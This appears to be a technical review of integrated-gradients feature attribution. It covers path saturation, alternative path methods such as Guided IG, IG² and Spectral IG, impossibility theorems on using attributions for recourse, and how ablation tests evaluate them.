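Integrated gradients starts at the baseline to include gradients from before the output levels off. But the path continues to the input, so the method also includes gradients from the part where the output is flat. Miglani and colleagues measured how much of the final attribution comes from that flat part.

They computed integrated gradients (IG) for the logit of the labelled class on 2,500 ImageNet images and three networks, using a baseline of zeros and 200 steps. They split each path where the logit had made 90% of its rise, which for Inception-v3 was on average 28% of the way along, and added up the gradients on each side separately. They call the sum for the steep part Left IG and the sum for the flat part Right IG. The two add up to the full attribution.

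On Inception-v3, the flat part had about 2.5 times the norm of the steep part (the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared scores). The flat part was also closer to the full attribution, with a cosine similarity of 0.88 compared with 0.63 for the steep part, where 1 means the same pattern. The similarity between the two parts was only 0.26. On the other two networks, the flat part had 1.7 to 1.8 times the norm of the steep part. Individual gradients are smaller in the flat part, but there are more of them.

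If the flat part dominates, integrated gradients should behave somewhat like gradient × input, which uses only the gradient at the end of the path. *Pattern-Guided Integrated Gradients* (Schwarzenberg and Castle, 2020) tested both methods on VGG-16 by removing patches from 50,000 ImageNet images in order of their scores, and found that the two performed about equally. However, *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* found integrated gradients clearly better than gradient × input on ImageNet, including on a VGG network.

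### How the flat part can dominate a complete attribution

Completeness requires the steep part's scores to add up to 90% of the change in output and the flat part's to add up to 10%. It sets no limit on the size of the individual scores, because positive and negative ones can cancel. An example is

f(x1, x2, x3) = min(1, 4·x1) + 3·x2 − 3·x3, from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1).

The output rises from 0 to 1 over the first quarter of the path and then stays at 1. It reaches 90% of its rise at α = 0.225. The terms for x2 and x3 cancel at every point:

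| Part of the path | x1 | x2 | x3 | Sum | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep, up to α = 0.225 | 0.9 | 0.675 | −0.675 | 0.9 | 1.31 |
| Flat, from α = 0.225 | 0.1 | 2.325 | −2.325 | 0.1 | 3.29 |
| Whole path | 1 | 3 | −3 | 1 | 4.36 |

The flat part again has 2.5 times the norm of the steep part but accounts for only a tenth of the change in output.

The large scores in this example are not errors, because raising x2 alone from 0 to 1 would raise the output by 3. Such a pair can be useful in a trained network. In an example from Schwarzenberg and Castle, one feature carries a signal mixed with random noise, and a second feature carries only the noise. The model subtracts the second from the first to recover the signal. Integrated gradients gives the second feature a non-zero score, which they count as a failure because the feature contains no information about the answer. But the model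 uses that feature, so an attribution meant to describe the model should give it a non-zero score.

Some evidence suggests that the flat part of the path is less informative in image classifiers. Miglani and colleagues blacked out pixels from the highest score down, then from the lowest up, and measured the area between the two output curves. A larger area means a better ranking. On Inception-v3, the area was 0.284 for scores from the steep part, 0.249 for the full attribution and 0.157 for the flat part. Scores from the steep part also changed least when they added slight noise to the image. Each test ranked the three in the same order on all three networks.

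### Cutting or reweighting the path

The simplest remedy is to use Left IG alone. It is easy to interpret because its scores are exactly the ordinary integrated-gradients attributions for the image at the point where the path was cut. With a black baseline and a cut at 0.28, that image is the original photograph at 28% of its brightness. The scores sum to the full change in output between the baseline and this darker copy, which is 90% of the change for the original.

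However, Left IG leaves out whatever the network does between the faded copy and the actual photograph. In the three-feature example, x2 gets 0.675 instead of 3, even though its effect on the output is the same everywhere. The position of the cut also depends on the model, so linearity can fail.

Explaining the probability instead of the logit also makes the flat part contribute less, but only if the network is nearly certain there, so Miglani and colleagues don't regard it as a general solution. They advise users to plot the output and the size of the gradient along the path, and to compare Left IG with the full attribution when the flat part contributes a lot.

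A cut gives every gradient a weight of 1 or 0. Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated Decision Gradients*, use a continuous weight instead, the rate at which the output is changing:

IDG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i · df/dα dα,

with both derivatives taken at the point α on the straight path. Where the output is flat, df/dα is zero and the gradients there count for nothing, however large they are.

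Walker and colleagues state that their method keeps completeness if the output never falls along the path, but their formula does not. Its scores add up to the integral of (df/dα)², whereas completeness requires the integral of df/dα. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x) between 0 and 2, df/dα is 2 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so x scores 2 although the output rises by only 1. The method also violates linearity, because doubling the model's output quadruples the scores. If the output falls along the path, the weight is negative and reverses the sign of the gradients. For f(x) = −x between 0 and 1, x scores +1 although it lowered the output. The scores can still rank pixels, but they don't divide the change in output among the pixels.

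Walker and colleagues tested the ranking on 5,000 ImageNet images with three networks and four measures, and their method had the best result in all 12 comparisons. The insertion score is high if adding the top-ranked pixels quickly restores the prediction. On ResNet101, it was 0.592 for their method and 0.498 for integrated gradients. The deletion score, for which lower is better, was 0.108 for their method and 0.181 for integrated gradients.

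About half of this gain depended on where they placed the steps. They first measure the output at 50 evenly spaced points, then distribute 50 gradients among the intervals in proportion to the output's rise in each. A flat interval can receive no steps, which effectively leaves it out. In a separate test on ResNet101, the insertion score was 0.513 for integrated gradients, 0.546 for their method with even steps and 0.586 with steps placed this way.

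*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* changes the weights in the opposite direction. It draws many starting points between the baseline and the input, computes integrated gradients from each one, and averages the results. A gradient near the input lies on almost every one of these shortened paths, while a gradient near the baseline lies on few. If the starting points are evenly distributed, the average equals a single integral in which the gradient at α has a weight of α:

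PS-IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ α · ∂f/∂x_i dα.

A program can therefore compute these scores as quickly as ordinary integrated gradients, without drawing random points. But when the output levels off early in the path, the method puts the most weight on the flat part. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x) between 0 and 2, the score is 0.25, compared with 1 for ordinary integrated gradients. The scores add up to the output at the input minus the average output along the path, so they don't satisfy standard completeness.

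Its main claimed benefit is stability. The paper proves that if the gradients along the path contain independent random noise, the variance of each score is a third of that with ordinary integrated gradients, and confirms this on three small formulas with artificial noise. However, the scores can also shrink. In a linear model they are half as large, and halving the ordinary scores would cut their variance to a quarter, so the noise is about 15% greater relative to the size of the scores.

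### Choosing the route from the gradients

Other methods keep every part of the path but take a different route. *Guided Integrated Gradients* tries to stay away from places where irrelevant pixels have large gradients. A program computes it as follows:

1. Start at the baseline.
2. Compute the gradient at the current point.
3. Among the features that have not yet reached their values in the input, find the 10% with the smallest absolute derivatives.
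4. Move only these features towards their values in the input, so that the total remaining distance shrinks by one step's share.
5. Add each moved feature's derivative times its movement to its score.
6. Repeat from step 2 until every feature has reached its final value.

The method delays changing features with large derivatives, since those derivatives may shrink in the meantime. The scores satisfy completeness but not always linearity. Each step also depends on the one before, so a program can't process the points for one image in parallel.

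The path doesn't affect the scores if the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, so x2 and x3 still score 3 and −3 in the three-feature example above. Where features interact, moving the weakest one first can give it credit that the straight path gives to a stronger one. For min(1, x1 + 2·x2) between (0, 0) and (1, 1), the derivatives at the start are 1 and 2, so Guided IG moves x1 first. This raises the output to its limit of 1, and moving x2 then adds nothing. Guided IG therefore gives scores of (1, 0), while the straight path gives (1/3, 2/3).

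On ImageNet with an Inception network, *Guided Integrated Gradients* compared each method's scores with object locations that people had marked, using the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect agreement. Guided IG scored 0.712 and integrated gradients 0.655. On 165 retinal photographs, Guided IG did much worse than integrated gradients, with 0.619 against 0.833. Forcing its path to return to the straight path at 20 evenly spaced points, called anchors, raised its AUC on the retinal photographs to 0.863 but lowered it on ImageNet to 0.696.

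They also tried to test Guided IG without human annotation. They followed a loop from a photograph through two random points and back, so the total change in output was zero. Averaged over all possible loops, every feature's score is zero, because each loop cancels with its reverse. Measured against zero, the squared errors of Guided IG were 3.6 to 5.2 times smaller than those of integrated gradients. But this test favours any method that produces small scores, and Guided IG is designed to move features while their gradients are small.

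Zhuo and Ge (2024), in *IG²*, change both the route and the baseline. Their method starts at the input and works backwards:

1. Choose a reference image r from another class.
2. Compute h(x) and h(r), the activity that the input and the reference produce in the network's second-to-last layer.
3. Find the gradient g of the squared distance ‖h(z) − h(r)‖² at the current image z, which at first is x.
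4. Replace z with z − η·g/‖g‖, where η is the step size.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a fixed number of times. The last image becomes the baseline.
6. Follow these images back to x, and add up the derivative of the class score times each feature's movement.

Along the path, the network's response to the image becomes increasingly similar to its response to the reference, so the class score usually falls quickly and the path leaves the plateau early. Zhuo and Ge average the attributions over several references. On ImageNet with Inception-v3, their method's AUC against human annotation was 0.805, compared with 0.536 for integrated gradients with a black baseline and 0.599 for Guided IG.

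A further experiment separates the two changes. It uses maps of defects on silicon wafers, where experts had marked the faulty areas:

| Path | Baseline | AUC | Attribution inside marked area | Adding top pixels (higher is better) | Deleting top pixels (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | Black | 0.732 | 0.342 | 0.829 | 0.061 |
| Straight | From IG² | 0.845 | 0.510 | 0.842 | 0.041 |
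| From IG² | From IG² | 0.849 | 0.551 | 0.898 | 0.036 |

The new baseline brings most of the gain on three of the four measures. The route matters most when pixels are added.

With small enough steps, IG² satisfies completeness relative to its constructed baseline, but the meaning of that baseline is less clear. The search for it uses the same optimisation as an adversarial attack, which alters an image to fool a network. Zhuo and Ge argue that the result isn't an attack because the image may change as much as necessary. They also claim that the baseline stays close to real images of the other class, but similar activity in one layer doesn't guarantee this. The user has to choose the step size and the references. References from similar classes produce less noise but cover less of the object.

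### From coarse structure to fine detail

A path can also depend on the image alone. Blur IG, which Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan introduced in 2020, starts with a heavily blurred copy of the image and gradually sharpens it, to avoid intermediate images that contain artificial detail. The method only works for images. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* finds that Blur IG's attributions concentrate on the edges of objects.

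Spectral IG, the method that this paper proposes, also moves from coarse to fine but can start from a black image. It treats the difference between the image and the baseline as a grid of numbers for each colour, and uses singular value decomposition to write each grid as a sum of layers. Every layer is a column pattern multiplied by a row pattern, and has a size σ. In photographs, the largest layers usually contain the broad shapes and the smallest ones contain fine texture and noise. If σ1 is the size of the largest layer, layer i starts to appear at

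s_i = 0.6 · (1 − σ_i/σ1),

then grows at a steady rate and is complete at s_i + 0.4. The largest layer therefore appears between α = 0 and α = 0.4, a layer half its size between 0.3 and 0.7, and the smallest layers between about 0.6 and 1. The scores add up gradient times movement along this route, as in any path method.

On ImageNet with ResNet18, Spectral IG raised DiffID, the combined insertion and deletion score, from 0.159 to 0.342. It took 16% longer than integrated gradients. However, a test on 500 images shows how much the gain depends on the baseline:

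| Path | Black baseline | Average image | Blurred image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided IG | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral IG | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

With a blurred baseline, the advantage over the straight path shrinks from 0.189 to 0.010. A user could therefore get most of the improvement by keeping the straight path and changing the baseline, although Spectral IG is the least sensitive to the choice of baseline.

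Spectral IG satisfies completeness, but not the symmetry axiom that singled out the straight path. The paper proves instead that if rotating or mirroring an image never changes the model's output, the attributions rotate or mirror with the image. This doesn't cover two interchangeable pixels within one image. For example, a model might multiply the top two pixels of a two-by-two image that is all white except for the bottom right pixel. With a black baseline, the straight path gives each of the top pixels 0.5, whereas Spectral IG gives 0.28 to the left one and 0.72 to the right one.

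Pixels also overshoot along the path. The top left pixel reaches 116% of full brightness before returning to 100%, and the bottom right pixel, which is black at both ends, temporarily turns grey. Intermediate images can thus contain values that no real image has. The method is also less useful outside images. In a small test on text, it came close to integrated gradients only when the layers appeared almost together, which makes the path nearly straight.

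### Keeping the intermediate images realistic

A half-bright photograph or a mixture of two images may be unlike the images the model was trained on, so some researchers use a generative model to keep the path among realistic images. Enhanced Integrated Gradients (2020) and Manifold Integrated Gradients (2024) use a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then reconstructs it. The first method moves in a straight line between the codes of the baseline and the input. The second follows the shortest curve, with length measured by how much the reconstructed image changes. Denoising Diffusion Path (2024) uses a diffusion model, which creates images by removing noise step by step.

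*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* found that neither autoencoder method improved much on the straight path. On ImageNet, their DiffID scores were within 0.01 of the scores for integrated gradients on all three networks, and on photographs of pets they were lower on all three. The test may not have suited these methods, because they are designed to stay among real images and the baseline was a black image.

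A realistic path may not avoid saturation either. If a network classifies every image along a long stretch of the path as a dog with full confidence, its output is flat along that stretch. Methods that build such paths also need a second trained model, such as an autoencoder, so the attributions depend on both models. If the autoencoder reproduces the input only approximately and the path ends at the reconstruction, the scores explain the output for the reconstruction, not for the original photograph.

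### Whether the gains hold in other researchers' tests

Each of these methods did well in the paper that introduced it, where the researchers chose the datasets, measures and settings. Some evidence comes from later papers that used the methods as competitors:

| Method | Tested by | Result compared with integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Left IG | Walker and colleagues | Better in all 12 comparisons |
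| Guided IG | Walker and colleagues | Better in all 12 comparisons |
| Guided IG | Zhuo and Ge | Better on three of four measures on ImageNet, two of four on faces |
| Guided IG | *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* | Better on ImageNet, worse on pets with two of three networks |
| IG² | *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* | Better on ImageNet and pets, much worse on flowers |
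| Blur IG | *Guided Integrated Gradients* | AUC on ImageNet with Inception of 0.662 against 0.655 |
| Blur IG | *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* | DiffID on ImageNet with InceptionV3 of 0.347 against 0.192 |

Left IG has the most consistent results, but they come from a single paper that tested only ImageNet. Guided IG usually helps on ImageNet but not reliably elsewhere. On the flower photographs with ResNet18, IG² had a DiffID of 0.019, compared with 0.177 for integrated gradients. The settings may partly explain this difference, since Zhuo and Ge report that the choice of reference affects the results. Whether Blur IG's gain is negligible or large probably depends on the measure and the baselines.

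Each of these papers proposes a rival method, so none is a neutral comparison, and many of the measures share the same weaknesses. Agreement with human annotation is higher when scores fall on the object, whether or not the network uses those pixels. *Guided Integrated Gradients* included an edge detector that does not use the network, and on the Open Images dataset the detector's AUC was 0.606, compared with 0.557 for integrated gradients. Insertion and deletion scores do use the network, but they can be biased towards a baseline that resembles whatever replaces the missing pixels.

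The paper on Spectral IG used the widest range of tests. It also retrained a network after removing the top-ranked pixels, used a deletion test designed to stop the shape of the removed area from revealing the class, and compared the attributions with object locations. Spectral IG did best or nearly best on all the tests, so its gain is less likely to come from one favourable measure. However, in the main tests Spectral IG used a black baseline and Blur IG a blurred one, so the comparison did not isolate the effect of the path.

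A decisive comparison would test every path with every baseline on the same images and networks, using enough steps for the individual scores to converge. Researchers who had proposed none of the methods would choose the measures in advance. The test on 500 images comes closest to this design, and in it Guided IG did worse than the straight path once both started from a blurred image.

The comparison should also include models whose workings are known, some with cancelling features that the model uses and others with features that it ignores. Tests on photographs alone can't show whether a method with a cleaner map has removed noise or hidden part of what the network does. If Left IG and Integrated Decision Gradients removed only the scores of ignored features, that would support discarding the flat part of the path. If they also shrank the scores of cancelling features, as Left IG does in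 the three-feature example, their maps would be cleaner but less faithful to the model.

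## Whether attributions predict what happens when a feature changes

A complete attribution divides the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at the baseline among the features. People often treat the scores as predictions of what the model would do if a feature changed. For example, a loan applicant who sees a large positive score for income may conclude that earning more would improve her chances. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that such conclusions may be no better than guesses. They recommend first defining the question, such as whether a higher income would help, and then running the model on changed inputs to answer it.

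A single feature is enough to show the problem. Take a baseline of 0, an input of 1 and two models:

f(x) = x

g(x) = 3x up to x = 0.5, and 2 − x after that

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.5 | Output at 1 | Output at 1.1 | Attribution of x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| g | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |

Any complete method gives x a score of 1 in both models, because the output rises from 0 to 1 and no other feature contributes to the change. For g, integrated gradients averages a slope of 3 over the first half of the path and a slope of −1 over the second. But someone at x = 1 who wants a higher output should raise x under f and lower it under g. A score of zero can also mislead. For 4x(1 − x), x scores 0 because the output is 0 at both x = 0 and x = 1, although the slope at x = 1 is −4.

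### What the theorem rules out

Bilodeau and colleagues describe the user's task as a choice between two groups of models. For example, F0 might contain the models whose output rises when feature j increases within a distance δ of its current value, and F1 the models whose output falls. The user knows the input and the baseline, but sees only the attributions Φ(f) of the model f. A test h turns these attributions into a probability of choosing F1. Its quality depends on how it does on the least favourable models:

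- Specificity is the lowest value of 1 − h(Φ(f)) over all models in F0.
- Sensitivity is the lowest value of h(Φ(f)) over all models in F1.

The theorem is that, for a rich enough class of models, every test based on a complete and linear attribution has

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 + 0.5, and always choosing F1 achieves 0 + 1, so in the worst case no test that uses the attributions beats a guess that ignores them. The theorem covers integrated gradients and SHAP, which averages Shapley values over a set of baselines.

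The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that the baseline lies more than δ away from that value. If the baseline is a whole dataset, only one example needs to be that far away.

It also assumes that the model class contains models that follow either of the two behaviours near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Large enough ReLU networks can represent any piecewise linear function, so they meet this condition for simple behaviours such as rising or falling.

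### Building two models with the same scores

The proof constructs a model that has any chosen behaviour near the input and any chosen attribution. Suppose the input is 1, the baseline is 0 and δ is 0.1, and we want an output of 2 − x between 0.9 and 1.1. The output at the input is then 1, so completeness fixes the score at 1 − f(0). To get a particular score, we choose f(0) and draw a straight line from there to the output of 1.1 at x = 0.9:

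| Desired score | Output needed at 0 | Slope between 0 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.22 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.11 |
| −5 | 6 | −5.44 |

All three models behave identically near the input. The same method can produce a model that rises near the input and also has a score of 1. A test that uses only the score cannot distinguish between the rising and falling models. If it chooses F1 with probability h, it is correct for one model with probability h and for the other with probability 1 − h, so the two probabilities add up to 1.

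With more features, the constructed model depends on only one of them. Bilodeau and colleagues use linearity to reduce this case to a model with one feature. Their version of the axiom requires that, when a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. The result can also apply to methods that sometimes violate linearity. For example, Guided Integrated Gradients still attributes the whole change in output to the only feature that affects it.

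Some later papers describe the theorem incorrectly. Sarpong and Commey present it as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, write that it proves completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but integrated gradients has both properties. The theorem limits what users can infer from a method that is complete and linear.

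### Where the gradient does better

Bilodeau and colleagues contrast this with the local gradient. They consider the task of distinguishing models whose output changes by at most δε/2 when a feature moves by up to δ from models whose output changes by more than δε. They state that the gradient does this perfectly once δ is small enough. Integrated gradients and SHAP do no better than guessing, however small δ is, as long as the baseline lies outside the range in which the feature moves.

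How small δ has to be depends on the model. The published result uses one δ for a whole class of models, but no single δ works for all ReLU networks. For any δ, some network is flat at the input and becomes steep at distance δ/2, so its gradient at the input is zero, like that of a constant function. The result does hold for a class of models whose slopes change by at most β per unit of distance. The error of the linear approximation is then at most βδ²/2. If δ is at most ε/(2β), this error is at most δε/4, and a threshold of 3ε/4 on the size of the gradient separates the two groups.

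A later theorem leads to a similar condition. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) define an explanation as informative if it narrows the models a user thinks possible after seeing a prediction to a set that is less able to fit random labels. If those models include all differentiable functions with outputs between −1 and 1, a gradient isn't informative, because a tiny adjustment around the input can give any of these functions the required gradient. It becomes informative if limits are placed on both the size of the functions' gradients and how fast they change, but limiting their size alone isn't enough.

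They also prove that SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative for trees of limited depth, given enough data points. They prove nothing about integrated gradients, but suggest it might behave differently from the plain gradient because its path covers a larger region. SHAP also uses a large region, so a large region alone doesn't guarantee that an attribution is informative.

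The problem also arises outside the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues consider the models a·xⁿ − x, where n is at least 2 and a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. They explain the output at x = 1, with baselines for which the average of xⁿ is between 0.5 and 1. The attribution and the slope then have opposite signs between 25% and 50% of the time.

The calculation also assumes that the average baseline is 0, which the statement of the result omits. This assumption greatly affects how often the attribution and the slope disagree in sign. With n = 2 and baselines of −0.8 and 0.8 in equal numbers, the attribution is 0.36a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1, so the signs disagree for a between 0.5 and 2.78, about 31% of the time. With 0.8 as the only baseline, the attribution is 0.36a − 0.2, and the signs disagree only about 2% of the time.

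### Experiments on trained networks

Trained networks might not be like the models constructed in the proof, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested attribution methods on two practical tasks. The first was recourse, which means finding changes that would lead to a better decision. In this test, it meant deciding whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output. The second was finding spurious features, which affect the output but shouldn't, such as a watermark on an X-ray.

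The experiments used five tabular datasets, including credit approvals and wine origins, and three datasets of small images. Ten networks were trained on each dataset, and 20 test examples were explained for each network. For each feature, 20 copies of the example were made, and the feature was moved by up to 10% of its range in either direction. For images, this was done for ten randomly chosen pixels.

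In the recourse task, raising the feature was correct if the average output was higher for raised values than for lowered ones. The test recommended raising it if the feature's score exceeded a threshold. In the other task, a feature counted as influential if moving it made the output vary more than in 80% of comparison cases, and the test used the absolute value of the score. The researchers tried 40 thresholds to see the whole trade-off between false alarms and missed features.

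SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but all five methods were close to guessing on images. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that networks trained on tabular data may be simpler, which would make the local slope a better guide to the effect of larger changes.

The recourse test puts integrated gradients at a disadvantage. For a linear model with coefficient w, the score is w(x − x′), where x′ is the baseline. If w is positive and x is below the baseline, the score is negative, although raising x would raise the output. One of the two baselines for tabular data was the average of each feature, so many values were below it. SHAP has the same problem because it compares the input with the training data. Dividing each score by x − x′ would give w for a linear model, but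 the test did not do this.

The other baseline set every feature to its minimum, so x − x′ was never negative. This baseline generally gave better results, which may be partly because it avoided the sign problem. The factor x − x′ also affects the search for spurious features, because a feature close to its baseline gets a score near zero however steep the model is. Integrated gradients used only 20 steps, the low end of the range that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend.

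These problems weaken the experiments as evidence about integrated gradients on tables. They don't affect the theorem, which covers every possible test, including one that divides by x − x′. They also don't explain why the gradient did poorly on images, where moving one pixel by 10% is a small change. The researchers report that when they moved features by less than 1%, the output sometimes did not change because of limited numerical precision, so rounding may have affected some of the image results.

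### Querying the model directly

The simplest way to find the effect of a specific change is to make it and run the model. Running each model once at x = 1.1 gives 1.1 for f and 0.9 for g, so the increase in x raises f's output and lowers g's.

Checking whether a model ignores a feature is harder, because the output might respond only to certain values. Bilodeau and colleagues propose this procedure:

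1. Choose how far the feature may move, δ, and the smallest response that matters, ε.
2. Draw n random values of the feature within that range.
3. Run the model on each, with the other features unchanged.
4. Conclude that the model uses the feature if any output differs from the original.

A model that ignores the feature never triggers a false alarm. The chance of missing a response depends on L, the largest amount by which the output can change per unit of the feature. If the output differs by ε at some point, it also differs at all points less than ε/L away. A random value falls in this region with probability 2ε/(Lδ), so the probability that all n values miss it is

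(1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

If p features move together, the probability of a hit on each run falls to (2ε/(Lδ))^p. Bilodeau and colleagues give the example of ten pixels that may contain a watermark, with L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01. Each run has about a 1 in 9,500 chance of detecting the response, so a 90% chance of finding it takes about 22,000 runs (they give roughly 20,000).

The formula is still too optimistic because it assumes that the response is not at the edge of the permitted range. In the worst case, the response is in a corner, where the region is half as wide in each of the ten directions, and a 90% chance of success takes about 22 million runs. For a single feature, 11 runs are enough even in the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features, however the queries are chosen, unless the user knows more about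 the model.

Other explanation methods that query a model with masked inputs face a related limit. *The Query Channel* (Karakaya and Ercetin, 2026) treats the explanation as a message sent over a communication channel, with each query carrying a limited amount of information. If the explanation requires more information than the queries can supply, the probability of recovering it exactly approaches zero. For example, there are about 10 billion ways to choose 10 important regions out of 50, so identifying the right set would take at least 34 yes-or-no queries. The paper also reports that standard methods can fail even when the number of queries is sufficient in theory.

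A direct query shows how the model responds only to the exact change tested. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 32-year-old loan applicant with $4,000 in her account. The bank tells her she would get the loan with $14,000. By the time she has saved the money she is 34, and the model might treat a 34-year-old differently. It might even reject her for having more than $14,000.

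They propose that the bank should also state how far the advice remains valid. Their example uses a decision tree trained on German credit data. On the card, the bank tells an applicant to save 100 Deutschmarks. It adds that saving more would also work if she does not open a checking account, but that changing jobs or having more or fewer dependants might alter the decision. Such statements are fairly easy to verify for a decision tree, because it divides the inputs into boxes and gives the same decision throughout each box. Verifying them for a deep network could require the much slower solvers used to prove that a set of features is sufficient.

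### How far the replies succeed

Integrated gradients can be defended as a measure of how much each feature contributes to the change in output between the baseline and the input. Between 0 and 1, both f and g rise by 1, and x accounts for the entire rise, so a score of 1 is correct in both cases. This is a good defence of the method, but it does not justify using the scores to predict the effect of changing a feature. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers concluded from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' overall survival, which does not follow from completeness and linearity.

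Users can also choose the two endpoints to match the change they care about. With a baseline of 1 and an input of 1.1, x scores 0.1 under f and −0.1 under g. For one feature, this is the difference between two runs of the model. With several features, an attribution also divides the total change among them. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) does this for the change from an input to a counterfactual, an altered input with a different outcome, and also separates out interactions between features. But the shares don't predict what would happen if someone made only part of the change. For min(1, x1 + x2) between (0, 0) and (1, 1), integrated gradients gives each feature 0.5, although raising either one alone from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1.

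Another reply is that training may never produce worst-case models. The theorem doesn't prove that integrated gradients fails on any particular network, and the experiments are too limited to show how often it does. But a user relying on the scores still needs a reason to believe the network is an easier case. A limit on the network's slopes is not enough, because Bilodeau and colleagues note that their proof also holds under such a limit.

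A limit on how fast a model's slopes change helps attributions predict the effect of changing a feature. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, show that, for smooth models, any attribution that satisfies completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom equals the gradient times the difference from the baseline, plus a remainder that depends on the model's curvature. Their bound on the remainder assumes that a small change in the model's outputs can only cause a small change in the scores, which is not true of integrated gradients. For example, adding 0.01·sin(1000·(x1 − x2)) to a model never changes its output by more than 0.01, but for the input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0), it adds 10 to the score of x1 and subtracts 10 from the score of x2.

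If the gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance and the baseline is at a distance D from the input, the formula for integrated gradients implies that a feature's average slope along the path differs from its local slope at the input by at most βD/2. The average slope therefore has the same sign as the local slope whenever the local slope is larger than βD/2 in absolute value. When this bound is small, however, the average slope is close to the local gradient, which takes only one backward pass to compute. On a saturated network, the slopes change a great deal between the baseline and the input, so the guarantee is weakest in the cases that motivated integrated gradients.

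The bound also shows why a baseline near the input narrows the gap. The theorem no longer applies if the baseline is within δ of the input. With a baseline of 0.9, for example, x scores 0.1 under f and −0.1 under g, which matches the direction in which each output is moving. But a nearby baseline can lie on the same plateau as the input, and then every feature scores zero. It also tests changes in only one direction. For min(1, x) at x = 1, a baseline of 0.9 gives x a score of 0.1, but raising x further has no effect.

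### From the model's output to the real outcome

Even a correct prediction about the model may not help the person affected. *Explanation Cards* notes that other features may change while she follows the advice. The bank may also retrain its model before she applies again. Caraker and colleagues prove that retraining a model with a different random seed can reverse the importance ranking of strongly correlated features, such as income and the ratio of debt to income. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable rankings. These rankings measure importance over a whole dataset, so they don't show how often advice to one applicant would change.

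A feature can also affect the prediction without being related to the outcome. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reviews evidence that gradients, integrated gradients, SHAP and counterfactual explanations all assign importance to such features. The noise-only feature in Schwarzenberg and Castle's example is one of them. If the signal came from a patient, raising that feature would lower the model's output but would not change the patient's condition. Both the feature's attribution and a direct query of the model would correctly show the drop in output.

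## How attributions are tested

Nobody has a list of correct attributions for an ordinary trained network, so researchers test attribution methods indirectly, usually by changing the input or the model and checking whether the effect fits the scores. A poor result is hard to interpret. The attribution may be wrong, it may be right about a model that has learned something odd, or the altered inputs may be so unlike the training data that the model responds to them erratically.

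Inspecting attribution maps by eye isn't enough to tell whether they are correct. In 2016, Sundararajan and colleagues wrote that they had found no perfect test and had spent a lot of time inspecting maps, which they admitted was subjective and open to cherry-picking. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* shows how inspection can mislead, using images of handwritten digits with a patch in the top left corner whose brightness encodes the digit, from black for 0 to white for 9. A network trained on these images was over 99% accurate, and removing the patch confirmed that the network relied on it. Expected gradients highlighted the patch. An edge detector that did not use the network highlighted the digit, which most people would consider the better explanation.

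### Ablation curves

An ablation curve shows how a model's output falls as a program removes features in order of their scores. In 2016, Sundararajan and colleagues ranked the pixels of 150 random ImageNet photographs and blacked out the top 5,000, about 10% of each image, in 50 steps of 100 pixels. At each step, they computed the average drop in the class score up to that point. The drops were larger when they ranked the pixels by integrated gradients than by the local gradient.

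The main objection is that a photograph with thousands of blacked-out pixels is unlike the images the network was trained on. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 classifier fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on such images reached 63.53%. The altered images therefore still contained most of the information needed for classification, and the original network failed mainly because it had not been trained on images like these.

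*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* responds to the objection that ablation runs the model on unusual inputs by pointing out that integrated gradients does too, since it uses the intermediate images along the path. Anyone who rejects ablation for this reason should have the same doubts about integrated gradients.

The 2016 test also favoured integrated gradients because it removed pixels by turning them black, and the method used a black image as its baseline. In a linear model, blacking out a pixel lowers the output by exactly that pixel's integrated-gradients score, so no other ranking can make the output fall faster. The gradient ranking may include pixels that are already black, and blacking those out changes nothing. The blurred baseline had a similar advantage when the test replaced pixels with blurred ones. A fairer test would use several replacements, including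 some that none of the methods uses as a baseline.

Removing features tests whether they are necessary, so it can undervalue a set chosen because it is sufficient, such as x1 alone in min(1, x1 + x2). EVAL-X and insertion curves, which add the top-ranked features instead of removing them, suit such sets better.

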